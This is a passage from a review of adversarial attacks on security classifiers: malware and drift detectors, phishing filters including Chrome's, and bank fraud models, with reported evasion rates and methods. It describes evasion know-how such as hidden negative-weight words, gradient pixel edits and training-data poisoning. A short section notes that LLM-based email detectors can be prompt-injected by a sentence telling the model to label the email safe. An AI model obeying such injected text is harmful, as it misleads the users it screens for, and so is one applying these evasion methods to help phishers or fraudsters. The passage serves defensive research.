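Against commercial scanners, the learned strategy could do worse than random changes. On one set of files, the median number of VirusTotal's 65 scanners that flagged a file was 54 before any changes, 26 after the trained program's changes, and 16 after random ones. A later program evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time but commercial scanners only 2.31% of the time on average, while random changes evaded the scanners 11.65% of the time. Both programs had apparently learned quirks of one research model that the commercial products did not share.

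Other attacks have evaded commercial products far more often. One program reportedly evaded commercial scanners 32% to 48% of the time. A more recent one got 92.63% and 98.52% of files past two highly rated antivirus products, compared with 17.33% and 14.93% for an older method. Each program's developers chose their own test files and products, so these figures cannot be used to rank the programs. Still, they make it hard to argue that commercial products are safe from automated evasion.

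VirusTotal results also need careful interpretation, because the service reports each scanner's verdict on a file that has not been run. If a scanner misses a malicious program there, the same company's product on a victim's computer may still stop the program once it starts to encrypt documents or contact a server.

### The attacks of 2026

Four preprints from 2026 alter malware in different ways. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, make malware appear to use the same operating-system functions as one type of harmless software, such as office tools. *PhantomCall* (2026) adds small functions that run but have no effect, which changes the map of which parts of the program call which others. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, transplant pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five existing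 attack programs on a large scale to produce a public collection of altered malware.

| Study | Target | Type of target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dautartas and colleagues | A combination of models they built | Research | Share of malware caught fell from 87.5% to 30% |
| Dautartas and colleagues | Static scanners on VirusTotal | Commercial | 54.5% fewer scanners flagged the files, on average |
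| *PhantomCall* | Three Windows classifiers | Research | 85–100% evasion |
| McFadden and colleagues | Seven Android classifiers | Research | 78.8% evasion on average |
| Košťál and Jureček | EMBER | Research | 98.35% and 92.20% evasion on two sets of files |

The highest evasion rates in the table are hard to interpret, partly because EMBER missed much of Košťál and Jureček's malware before they altered it. It detected 42.1% of the original files in the set with the 98.35% evasion rate, and 73.4% in the other. The altered files include some that EMBER had already missed in their original form. If the evasion rates count those files, the alterations caused only part of the measured evasion. The researchers also ran up to six versions of the attack on each file and kept the best outcome.

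Dautartas and colleagues provide the table's only new evidence about products, but it does not show that the malware would have reached a victim. If 40 scanners had flagged a file before the attack, a 54.5% reduction would leave about 18 still flagging it. An attacker needs to get past the product the victim uses, and an average across many scanners does not show how often that happened.

Some files that evade detection may also no longer work as malware. *PhantomCall* ran a sample of its evasive files in a sandbox and found that between 86% and 97% still behaved maliciously, depending on the target. Counting the rest as successful evasions inflates the evasion rate.

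McFadden and colleagues came closest to reproducing the feedback that a product gives. Their attacker saw only the verdict, "harmless" or "malicious", and tried to use few queries. He first practised on a substitute model, as in an ordinary transfer attack. He then reused the strategy he had learned there, including when to change a file again and when to submit it, rather than the files that had fooled the substitute. This succeeded 82% more often, in relative terms, than reusing the files. The advantage held across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, though all the targets were research models.

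### Training a detector on attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training on evasive malware. In the 2018 reinforcement-learning study, this reduced the success of a new ransomware attack from 12% to 8%. *PhantomCall* reduced its own attack's success to between 26% and 83%, depending on the classifier. It also presents rules for detecting the unusual structure of the altered programs. The rules caught every altered program but wrongly flagged between 9.5% and 17.4% of harmless ones, a rate few users would tolerate.

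McFadden and colleagues had better results with Android detectors. After they trained the detectors on their own attack, attackers with full access to the model succeeded less than 17% of the time. A model trained on an older attack was more than five times as vulnerable to the new attack.

The protection weakened when attackers could make kinds of changes that the defender had not trained on. PDFrate's defence had failed in a similar way twelve years earlier, although the newer defence worked against at least one attack it had not been trained on. Android malware also changes over time, so the detectors needed regular updates with recent examples. Ordinary updates restored accuracy on new malware but made the models easier to evade. McFadden and colleagues had to include evasive examples in each update to maintain both accuracy and resistance to evasion.

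Attackers can also exploit retraining. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware, labelled as harmless, to a classifier's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. To do this to a vendor's classifier, an attacker would need to get the malware mislabelled, perhaps by first evading the scanners the vendor relies on for its labels.

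### Getting past a drift detector as well

Because malware keeps changing, some researchers propose running a drift detector alongside the classifier. The drift detector sends the files least like anything in the training data to a human analyst. Malware then evades detection only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector does not flag it as unusual.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked malware classifiers and drift detectors together, all of them research models. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data, trained substitute models on it and searched for a single set of changes that would work on any malicious file. Against the classifier alone, the attack succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time, and larger changes generally worked better.

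When the researchers added a drift detector called CADE, larger changes could make the attack less successful. CADE uses a neural network to place each file in a simplified space where similar files lie close together. It then measures how far the file is from the centre of each class and calculates

anomaly = |d − m| / (b × m)

where d is the file's distance from the centre, m is the median distance for that class's training files and b is a constant. CADE does this for both harmless and malicious files and uses the lower result.

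Suppose b is 1 and harmless programs typically lie at a distance of 2 from their centre. Malware altered to lie at a distance of 3 gets an anomaly score of 0.5 and may go unnoticed. A larger change might further raise the classifier's confidence that the file is harmless but move it to a distance of 10. Its anomaly score for that class then rises to 4, and the file goes near the top of the analyst's list unless it resembles typical malware.

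Another drift detector, Transcendent, evaluates files by their distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious. It classes a file far on the harmless side as typical, even if the file resembles no real program. Large changes designed to fool the classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the defender uses cannot be sure how much to change a file.

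Yang and colleagues studied a poisoning attack on malware classifiers. The attacker added a hidden pattern to harmless programs and shared them where a vendor might collect training data. Although the programs were correctly labeled, the retrained classifier learned to associate the pattern with harmless programs, so it misclassified malware that contained the same pattern. On the Windows data, 100 such programs were enough to make the classifier miss at least 87% of the malware with the pattern.

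With a drift detector in place, adding more poisoned programs could lower the attack's success rate. CADE's network must be able to rebuild each file from its position in the simplified space, so it cannot put many different files in the same spot. As poisoned programs accumulated, the network moved files with the pattern away from the centre of the harmless files, which made them look more unusual.

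These results depend on how many files people can check. The researchers assumed analysts would examine the 500 most unusual files from one month's data, about 8% of the Windows set and 12% of the Android set. According to figures cited in *PhantomCall*, security systems flag more than 450,000 new malicious files a day. At that volume, 500 files would be a tiny share, and an altered file could be fairly unusual without anyone looking at it. Yang and colleagues also changed feature values rather than working programs, although they allowed only changes they believed a real file could accommodate.

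### What vendors and test laboratories measure

Vendors have studied evasion themselves. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019), by researchers at McAfee, tested attacks on a detector trained on about 57,000 files. But in 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not its first priority. Apruzzese and colleagues reprint the discussion that followed.

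Konstantin Berlin, who led the team, pointed out that many simpler attacks already got past detectors. He also argued that finding the right changes to a file takes little effort compared with building a tool whose output varies enough that defenders cannot recognise the tool. He bet that if someone used most published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force the attacker to rewrite the tool.

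Battista Biggio, whose attacks on PDF detectors are described earlier, replied that his group had never claimed to defeat a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that some types of model were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Berlin's argument is convincing when the attackers are criminals who send the same kind of file to thousands of people. It is weaker when an intruder needs one file to work once, because Sophos might not see the file until the damage was done.

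A vendor may also lose little when its detector fails. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker who evades the detector and infects a customer's computers with ransomware. The customer pays the ransom or the cost of recovery, while the vendor's contract usually protects it from liability. The vendor might also earn money by helping with the recovery. It still has a reputation to protect, but customers need a way to compare products before a detector fails.

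Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs compare products by installing them on test computers and exposing them to current threats. They count how many threats each product stops and how many false alarms it raises. MITRE, which publishes the ATT&CK catalogue, re-enacts the known methods of real intruder groups and records which steps each product detects and, more recently, how many alerts it produces.

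These tests cover the whole product, including the behaviour monitoring that most academic studies leave out, and show how well it handles methods that criminals already use. To make the comparison fair, testers generally give every product much the same attacks. A malware author, however, can choose one product and keep altering a file until it passes. A product could block 99% of a laboratory's samples and still miss every file from someone who had spent a week learning to evade it. Tests of this design do not measure how long that learning would take.

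### A contest with attackers who adapt

The 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition did let attackers practise. Its malware contest, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, came a year before the phishing contest mentioned earlier. In the first phase, teams submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of the malware in a hidden test set, wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless files and return a result within five seconds. The rules that caught every *PhantomCall* file would have far exceeded the false-alarm limit.

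In the second phase, attackers received 50 malicious Windows programs and could change them in any way that kept them working. They could submit files to the detectors and see the scores, but could not inspect the detectors themselves. They aimed to get every program past as many detectors as possible.

*Against All Odds* (2020), by the winning defenders, describes an entry that combined signatures with machine-learning models and added a layer designed to detect attackers who queried the system repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware contestants submitted.

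The winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector, including that one. They hid each malicious program inside another program, a trick that malware authors already knew, and used no gradients or learned strategy. The 77% figure is an average over all the contestants' submissions, so a customer could not have told from it that one team could get everything through. The teams had submitted their detectors before the attacks began, so the contest did not test the rapid response that Berlin was counting on.

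## Phishing and spam detectors

In phishing, a criminal tricks a victim into handing over a password or a payment by imitation, such as copying a bank's login page or writing an email that seems to come from a colleague. Spam is unwanted bulk messaging, and some of it links to phishing pages. Mail services, browsers, social networks and security companies run classifiers to stop both.

Most of the malware studies measured what researchers could do to a detector, but for phishing there is also some evidence of what criminals do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, examines phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector, the records of an evasion contest, and the design of Facebook's defences against spam. The phishing pages are the main evidence for the title's claim about criminals.

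### What phishers did to a commercial detector

In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two of them, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts are weak evidence that adversarial attacks are rare, because someone has to notice a failure before reporting it. A person who loses a password to a phishing page seldom learns why the filter missed the page.

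A leading security company's phishing-page detector combines several image classifiers that do different jobs, such as identifying the logo or finding password boxes. Together they produce a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. The system blocks or allows the page automatically if the score is clear. Otherwise, human analysts decide, and the system learns from their answers. A phisher gets very little feedback, because he would have to subscribe to the company's product, open his own page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

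In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers limited their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often. Two of the researchers checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. By then they had reviewed 4,600 pages, so about 2% looked like possible evasion. The others were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

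The 100 pages used these tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking all interfere with optical character recognition, the software that reads text inside pictures. If the software cannot read the company's name, the detector has less evidence that the page is imitating that company, though a hurried visitor may still recognise the brand. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and can do so without access to a model's gradients.

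*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested a range of phishing-website detectors against realistic attacks that require few resources. The attacks typically reduced detection performance by 3–10%, and some detectors withstood the most realistic ones.

### What the sample leaves out

Apruzzese and colleagues write that the phishers' tactics have little in common with gradient-based attacks, but that they "cannot make such claims with certainty". A page does not show how it was designed, and the only sure way to find out would be to ask the phisher. When they presented the work in February 2023, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on their slides in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

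The choice of pages weakens the inference further. All 100 came from pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the sample excludes the phisher's real successes, which are the phishing pages it labelled legitimate with high confidence.

The better an evasion works, the less likely it is to appear in a sample of uncertain pages. Suppose the detector scores pages from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (phishing) and sends those between 0.4 and 0.6 to an analyst. If a phisher blurs a logo and lowers his page's score from 0.95 to 0.55, the page goes to an analyst and could end up in the study. A second phisher follows the gradient of a good substitute model and lowers his page's score to 0.05, so the system allows the page immediately and no analyst sees it. The study has a serious gap if real attackers push well past the threshold, as Biggio and Roli expect.

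Selecting pages by eye may have added to the problem. Reviewers can easily spot a blurred logo in a screenshot, but they might have missed a change of a few shades in scattered pixels and discarded the page as an ordinary copy.

The study shows that phishers try to evade image classifiers and that crude methods can make a commercial detector's verdict uncertain. It does not show how many of the 100 pages reached a victim, since analysts were there to catch them, or what share of all successful evasions used crude methods. Pages that the detector allowed and that victims or other companies later reported would be a better sample for estimating that share. Apruzzese and colleagues published the 100 screenshots, so others can check their classifications.

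### The phishing filter in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser first checks each address against a blocklist. Because new phishing pages take time to reach the list, Chrome also runs a classifier on the user's own computer. This gives attackers full access to the classifier, since anyone can reverse-engineer it.

In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, described how they did so. At the time the filter protected more than a billion users. It had 2,130 scoring rules, each with a weight, and all but the first rule depended on between one and four features of the page, such as a word or a part of the address. The filter calculated

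L = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ × (product of the feature values in rule i)

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

where the sum runs over rules 2 to 2,130 and Wᵢ is the weight of rule i. A missing feature has the value 0, which switches off any rule that needs it. The filter treated a page as phishing if its score was at least 0.5, which is the same as L being at least 0.

Google had tried to hide the features by storing only their hashes. A hash is a code that can't be directly turned back into the original word, but the same word always produces the same code, so the researchers hashed large collections of public text and looked for matches. Within about twelve hours, they had recovered 815 of the 1,009 features and 1,807 complete rules, or 84.8% of the rules.

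The researchers could then attack the filter much as the spammer attacked the three-word filter. One phishing page that imitated Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986 (L ≈ 6.6). Adding six words with negative weights reduced the score to 0.2784 (L ≈ −1.0), lowering L by an average of about 1.25 per word. They could hide such words by matching their colour to the background.

They also tried removing words that raised the same page's phishing score, for example by changing a singular to a plural. Altering four words lowered the score to 0.4591, just enough for the page to evade detection. Both methods worked on all 100 recent phishing pages tested in the then-current version of Chrome.

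Google's developers had considered such attacks but believed they would be limited or difficult, because a disguised page would no longer look right or work properly. The attack using hidden words disproved this. Liang and colleagues proposed a neural network as a defence, arguing that nobody could work out how its many layers combined the original features.

Chrome later gained a neural network that classifies screenshots, and in 2023 researchers from the same university defeated it too. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues used the network's gradient to find which pixels to change, without needing to understand its features. Because the version inside Chrome was a compressed model that could not calculate gradients, they first had to copy it out of the computer's memory and rebuild it in a form that could.

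Chrome shrinks each screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels before classifying it, which further complicated the attack. The researchers searched for a small change to the shrunken picture that would fool the model. They then used a second program to find the least conspicuous changes to the full-size page that would produce the altered picture after shrinking. They placed the changed pixels in a transparent layer over the page but behind its input boxes, so that visitors could still click and type.

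The method worked on all 135 phishing pages that the image classifier had caught. Preparing each page took an average of 10.7 minutes without a graphics card. Only 20 of the pages also had to get past the older rule-based classifier, and the hidden-word trick from 2016 still worked for those.

Miao and colleagues also showed original and altered pages to 23 computer science students and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students flagged 34.0% of the altered pages and 33.1% of the originals, so they could hardly tell the two apart. This supports the worry that someone reviewing screenshots of phishing pages could overlook a gradient attack.

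Both Chrome studies tested attacks on the part of Google's protection that runs on the user's computer. The 2023 study used locally hosted pages and a browser modified to check them, so it did not test Google's blocklist or the checks on its servers. A live page could still end up on the blocklist after someone reported it. However, Chrome reports a page to Google for further inspection when the rule-based classifier finds it suspicious, so a phisher who fools that classifier also avoids this report.

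With simple defences, the image classifier again caught most of the altered pages. But those pages had been designed to evade the original model, and a phisher with a copy of the improved one could search for new alterations that evade it. Running a classifier in the browser makes it fast and puts it where the page loads, but every update also gives attackers the new model.

The Chrome attacks suggest that computing gradients does not take much effort once somebody has written the tools. Writing the tools is difficult, and a phisher who can evade detection by blurring a logo has little reason to write them.

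### What the fewest queries cost

The phishing contest mentioned earlier, held from 6 August to 17 September 2021, shows that the number of queries an attack uses can be a poor measure of the effort it takes.

The organisers gave contestants the code of ten phishing pages and asked them to evade seven machine-learning detectors. Contestants could change the code in any way that left the page looking the same to a visitor. They could not inspect the detectors, but each one returned a probability that the page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The organisers ranked contestants by most evasions, then by fewest queries. A perfect score took at least 70 queries, one for each page on each detector.

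Four teams got every page past every detector:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners' attack used about half as many queries as the third-placed one. The two winners spent up to 84 person-days on the contest, while the third-placed contestant, who worked alone, spent up to 12. These are upper limits because the records include when teams submitted pages but not how many hours they worked. Even if the winners did no work before their first submission on day 31, they would have spent about 24 person-days, twice the third-placed contestant's upper limit.

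The winners used 288 fewer queries than the third-placed contestant. If skilled work costs $300 a day and they spent 72 more person-days, their attack would be cheaper only if each query cost more than $75. If they spent only 12 more, the threshold would be $12.50. A criminal testing pages against a product he has bought would be unlikely to pay either amount per query.

The winners used few queries because the rules rewarded it. The public leaderboard showed everyone from day 12 that winning required fewer than 608 queries. The winning team later said that it had first planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but gave up when it saw that the leader had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the team had been submitting pages since day 31, and the score of 343 did not appear until day 41. They still think that without the leaderboard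 the team might have chosen the approach that took more queries and less thought.

The fourth-placed attack may have taken the least human effort. It used 31 times as many queries as the winning attack, but Apruzzese and colleagues believe that a program made most of them. The top three teams relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages work. A query count doesn't measure that expertise, and research papers often omit the attacker's labour from their estimates.

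Outside a contest, an attacker may lose an account or attract an analyst's attention after a few dozen failed attempts. The contest imposed no such penalty and gave exact scores, which the commercial detector's attackers never received. A useful test would therefore also specify what happens to an attacker whose attempt fails.

### What Facebook's layers take away

Facebook's defences show how a large service makes attackers lose resources when an attempt fails. David Freeman, who co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. The paper's names for the four layers outlined earlier are automation, access, activity and application. Its example is a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link that people will click.

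The automation layer screens out scripts and bots, which blocks the easiest kind of query attack, in which a program submits thousands of variations. This layer would probably have stopped the contest's fourth-placed attack.

A spammer who works more slowly still needs an account to post on Facebook. Most malicious activity there comes from fake accounts or ones that criminals have taken over. The access layer tries to detect both, so every experiment puts an account at risk. The spammer can try other means of access, such as a stolen access token, which lets a program act on a user's behalf, or a fake advertiser's account.

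The activity layer then limits what a spammer can do with the account. It checks how quickly the account acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other users. This works because very few people who see a post for counterfeit sunglasses will buy a pair, so the spammer has to post a great deal. Suppose each post earns him one cent on average and he can make 20 posts a day without standing out. Each account then earns 20 cents a day, and he would need 500 accounts to make $100 a day. If he posts faster, he no longer looks like an ordinary user. Facebook accepts that this layer will miss a few patient spammers, since most would find posting so slowly unprofitable.

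The application layer is the only one that examines the content itself. It mostly catches real people who break the rules on a small scale, whose activity doesn't trigger the first three layers. In this layer, the company uses the kind of deep-learning classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer who has learned to disguise a picture from such a classifier must still get past the other three layers.

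The layers also share information. If the access layer rates an account as suspicious, but not enough to block it, the activity layer can allow it fewer actions, which gives a spammer fewer chances to experiment.

The four layers are not independent, so multiplying the fractions of spammers that each lets through would overestimate their combined effect. If each layer let through one spammer in ten and the layers were independent, only one in 10,000 would pass all four. But a criminal who takes over a real person's long-standing account may look legitimate to the access layer, and if he sends only a few messages, he may look normal to the activity layer too. Someone who wants one particular victim to open one link doesn't need to send many messages, so the content classifier may be his main obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much each layer stops, so they explain the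 design without measuring how well it works.

### Messages and pages written by language models

Language models make phishing content easier to disguise. Phishing emails used to contain many spelling and grammar mistakes, which helped both filters and readers spot them. Text from a language model has fewer mistakes and can resemble ordinary business writing. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of phishing written by language models, cites an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed. These signs are hard to verify, and the figure does not measure how many of the emails got past a filter.

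Few published tests involve a filter in use. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers had a language model rephrase phishing emails and sent them through Gmail's spam filter, the open-source filter SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint. Detection accuracy dropped substantially. The attack required no knowledge of the filters, and rephrasing costs almost nothing.

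How well a detector performs depends heavily on which language model wrote the text. Chen and colleagues tested published detectors as released, without retraining. They scored each one with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. An academic detector called SecureNet scored 0.64 on phishing written by a Llama model but only 0.19 when a Claude model wrote it by the same procedure. Another detector, T5-Phishing, scored −0.13 on the Llama model's phishing. On phishing written by GPT-5.4, T5-Phishing scored 0.41 and SecureNet scored 0.35. No single language model was the hardest for every detector, so a developer who tested with only one could get a very misleading result.

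SecureNet's score also depended on how a model had rewritten existing phishing messages, from 0.74 for one method to 0.46 for another. All these tests cover only the content of messages, not the stages of registering a web address and getting the email delivered, where a mail service has other chances to stop the phisher.

Text from a language model is not necessarily an adversarial input in the sense used here, because it may have been generated without any information about the detector. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), for example, tested a classifier on emails generated by language models. The researchers generated about 300, but the models' safety restrictions interfered and many of the emails were unconvincing, so they kept only 43 from ChatGPT and 45 from Llama. They reported that the classifier detected such emails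 effectively, but they did not rewrite the emails it caught to try to evade it. The test therefore measured how the classifier handled a new style of writing, which is closer to concept drift than to evasion.

A determined phisher would return each rejected message to the language model and ask for another version. This is a query attack in which the model generates the next attempt. Chen and colleagues list several similar published methods. As in other query attacks, the phisher would need to know which messages the filter had rejected.

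Some developers propose using language models as detectors. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 and found that they could identify phishing emails with more than 90% accuracy. But the models were vulnerable to attacks in other languages and to prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions to the model in the email, such as a sentence telling it to label the email as safe. Ordinary spam filters are not vulnerable to prompt injection because they count words and do not follow instructions.

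Language models can also build the fake websites used in phishing. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared pages written by language models with phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to copy well-known sites. The kits were more complete on average, but three of the strongest models produced working pages at a higher rate than the kits. The study measured how convincing the pages looked and whether they worked, but not whether a detector would catch them.

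This could still matter to detectors, because language models could make it cheap to vary an attack, which Berlin of Sophos considered the costly part. Pages from the same kit tend to share code, so a company that has identified one can look for the others. If a phisher has a language model write a new page for each campaign, the pages may have less in common, and the detector would have to recognise more of them without having seen similar ones.

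## Payment and banking fraud models

Banks and card companies use classifiers to score payments for signs of fraud, and they hold or refuse the suspicious ones. A phisher who has stolen a bank password or card number must still get past these classifiers to take the money. Unlike malware and phishing detectors, fraud models rely largely on the past activity of the customer or shop, which a thief has little control over.

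### From a payment to a score

A bank transfer reaches the fraud model as a short record. In the data used in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), the record's raw features were the customer, the amount, the time, the recipient's account and its country, and the internet address of the connection. The bank's software then looks up the customer's earlier transfers and computes aggregates, such as the number of transfers in the past hour, day or month, their total and average, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before.

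Suppose a customer made four transfers totalling €800 in the past 30 days, and €1,000 then goes from her account to a recipient she has never paid. Her 30-day transfer count rises to five and the total to €1,800. The new transfer is five times her previous average of €200, and the "new recipient" feature changes from 0 to 1. The same amount would hardly stand out for a small business that regularly sends suppliers €1,000.

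Card systems may also keep aggregates for each terminal (the shop's card reader or online checkout). *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a payment goes through only if both the model and a set of handwritten rules accept it. Investigators review the payments that look most like fraud.

The number of investigators affects the threshold for flagging a transaction. Carminati and colleagues assumed that a bank's investigators could check about 1% of each month's transactions, so their detectors ranked transactions by score and flagged the top 1%. A bank with fewer investigators would have to let more borderline transactions through.

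### Why methods built for images fit badly

A gradient attack on a fraud model would have to change aggregates, such as a customer's total for the month, which a thief can't send to a bank directly. He can only make a payment, and the bank computes the aggregates from that payment and an account history he did not create. A gradient search may therefore produce impossible values, such as a total for today that is higher than the total for the month.

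Carminati and colleagues also tested three image-style methods, assuming a hypothetical insider who could insert aggregates directly into the bank's system. Two of the methods evaded the model they were designed against more than 98% of the time, but their transfer rate was only 16.1%. The third succeeded only 12% of the time even before transfer. These methods would therefore have worked poorly for an outsider, even one who could set the aggregates.

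Fraudsters often can't see the customer's history either. A criminal who has taken over an online bank account may be able to read its past transactions, but one who has cloned a card usually knows nothing about its owner's shopping. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most card fraudsters ignore the owner's habits before their first fraud with a new card.

Queries also carry a risk for the attacker. In the phishing contest, entrants could submit a page thousands of times and risk only their place in the ranking. For a card thief, every query is an attempted fraud. If the bank accepts the payment, he makes money, but if it refuses, it may block the card. He then has to continue with another card, whose owner has different habits. He must decide how many cards to use for trying new kinds of payment and when to settle for one that works, which researchers call the exploration–exploitation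 tradeoff. The bank may retrain its model in the meantime.

In one respect, a thief has an easier task than someone attacking an image classifier, because people look at only a few of the most suspicious payments and his changes don't have to be imperceptible. He can choose any amount worth stealing and doesn't need to stay close to an original payment, so the distance limit used in image attacks has no real counterpart here.

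### Planning fraud on a substitute model

Carminati and colleagues used two sets of real transfers from one banking group. The first covered 548,833 transfers by 53,243 customers in 2012 and 2013, and the second covered 470,801 transfers by 58,481 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. Both sets contained only legitimate transfers, so the researchers added simulated frauds they had designed with banking experts.

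In one study, the attacker has access to a victim's account and can see a month of its history. He fully controls only the amount and time of a transfer. He has trained a substitute fraud model, which the researchers call an oracle. He runs each transfer he is considering through the oracle and makes only those it labels legitimate.

The researchers tested this attack against six detectors, using three strategies per victim: 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000. The evasion rate is the share of submitted frauds that the detector missed. The table gives the range across the three strategies for an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and had trained an oracle on the older set of transfers.

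| Detector | Recall on ordinary simulated fraud | Evasion rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 60–63% |
| XGBoost, another method based on decision trees | 93.6% | 80–87% |
| Active learning, which retrains on analysts' answers | 89.7% | 54–84% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression, a simple linear model | 46.2% | 98–100% |
| BankSealer, in use at the partner bank | 11.5% | 75–95% |

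Carminati and colleagues summarise their results as evasion rates from 60% to 100%, depending on the detector, though some of their individual results were as low as 45%. The highest rates in the table came from detectors that were already weak. BankSealer missed 88.5% of the ordinary simulated frauds before anyone tried to evade it, so its evasion rate of 75–95% is weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mostly treated transactions from abroad as suspicious. The random forest provides much better evidence because it missed about 4% of ordinary simulated frauds but about 60% of those planned with an oracle.

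The random forest was still risky to attack, because a thief who makes several transfers can be caught on any of them. When the thief planned five transfers of €15,000, 62% of the submitted frauds evaded the model, but it detected the attacks on 68% of victims. With 20 smaller transfers, it detected the attacks on 93% of victims. Carminati and colleagues thought these odds would deter a real criminal, who also risks prosecution.

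The active learning detector caught every attack that used many small transfers but only 36% of those that used a few large ones. A bank that tested it only against many small transfers would have overestimated how well it protected customers.

### Why more knowledge helped so little

The researchers repeated the attack with better-informed thieves. One had the transfers used to train the bank's detector, and another knew which features the detector used. Against the random forest, evasion rates were 57–59% for the first and 52–65% for the second, about the same as for the thief who had neither advantage. Against the neural network, the rates were 87–89% for the first and 85–93% for the second, compared with 85–89% for the thief who had neither.

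Part of the reason is probably that the thief controls only the amount and time of a transfer, so learning that the bank counts transfers per hour doesn't give him a new way to alter one. An oracle trained on different customers or features can also learn the main pattern, that transfers resembling the victim's usual ones tend to pass. But it cannot reproduce the detector's individual quirks, which explain many of the frauds that the oracle approved and the bank caught. Similarly, in Šrndić and Laskov's earlier attack on PDFrate, the training data added little once the attacker knew the features.

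A thief with full knowledge uses an exact copy of the detector as his oracle, and his evasion rate was 100% against every detector. That rate counts only the transfers he chose to make. Against the random forest, he went ahead with 32% of his planned €15,000 transfers, while the least informed thief went ahead with 70%. He stole €7.7 million from 320 simulated victims, slightly less than the €8.1 million stolen by the least informed thief. With this strategy, full knowledge removed the risk of being caught but didn't increase the amount stolen, though it did increase the amount with the other two strategies.

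The choice of detector made a larger difference to the bank. Against the least informed thief, using the random forest instead of logistic regression cut simulated losses by 50% to 72%.

All of this depends on the thief having bank transfers to train his oracle on, and banks guard such data closely. The oracle's data also came from the same banking group as the target's, so a thief with data from another bank, where customers behave differently, might have done worse.

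### Learning from each attempt

Lunghi and colleagues objected that infecting a victim's device to read the account history is far harder than stealing a card, which limits how many people could use such an attack. Their own attacker has no history and no training data, and learns only from whether each payment goes through. They describe a payment as

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

where x_c are the features the thief controls, such as the amount, x_k are those he knows but cannot change, such as the card's number, and x_u are those he doesn't know, such as the owner's recent spending. The fraud system f returns 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it accepts it, and the thief's reward is

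reward = 1 − f(x)

so each undetected fraud earns one point. The attack uses reinforcement learning, as the 2018 program that altered Windows malware did. For each payment, the program sees x_k, chooses x_c and learns from the result.

The experiments tested the attack on data from a simulator of customers and terminals, a public Kaggle dataset of European card payments from September 2013, and artificial clusters of points unrelated to payments. For each kind of data, they used a random forest and a neural network trained on that data, along with a rule that rejected any payment with an extreme value.

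FRAUD-RLA was compared with mimicry, in which the thief has a sample of genuine payments and imitates their general pattern. This sample gave mimicry an advantage, since FRAUD-RLA starts with no data. The table shows the share of frauds that succeeded.

| Data and attacker's position | Target | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 attempts | FRAUD-RLA, first 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, all features controllable | Random forest | 15% | 75% | 86% |
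| Simulator, all features controllable | Neural network | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulator, aggregates unknown | Random forest | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulator, aggregates unknown | Neural network | 80% | 97% | 33% |
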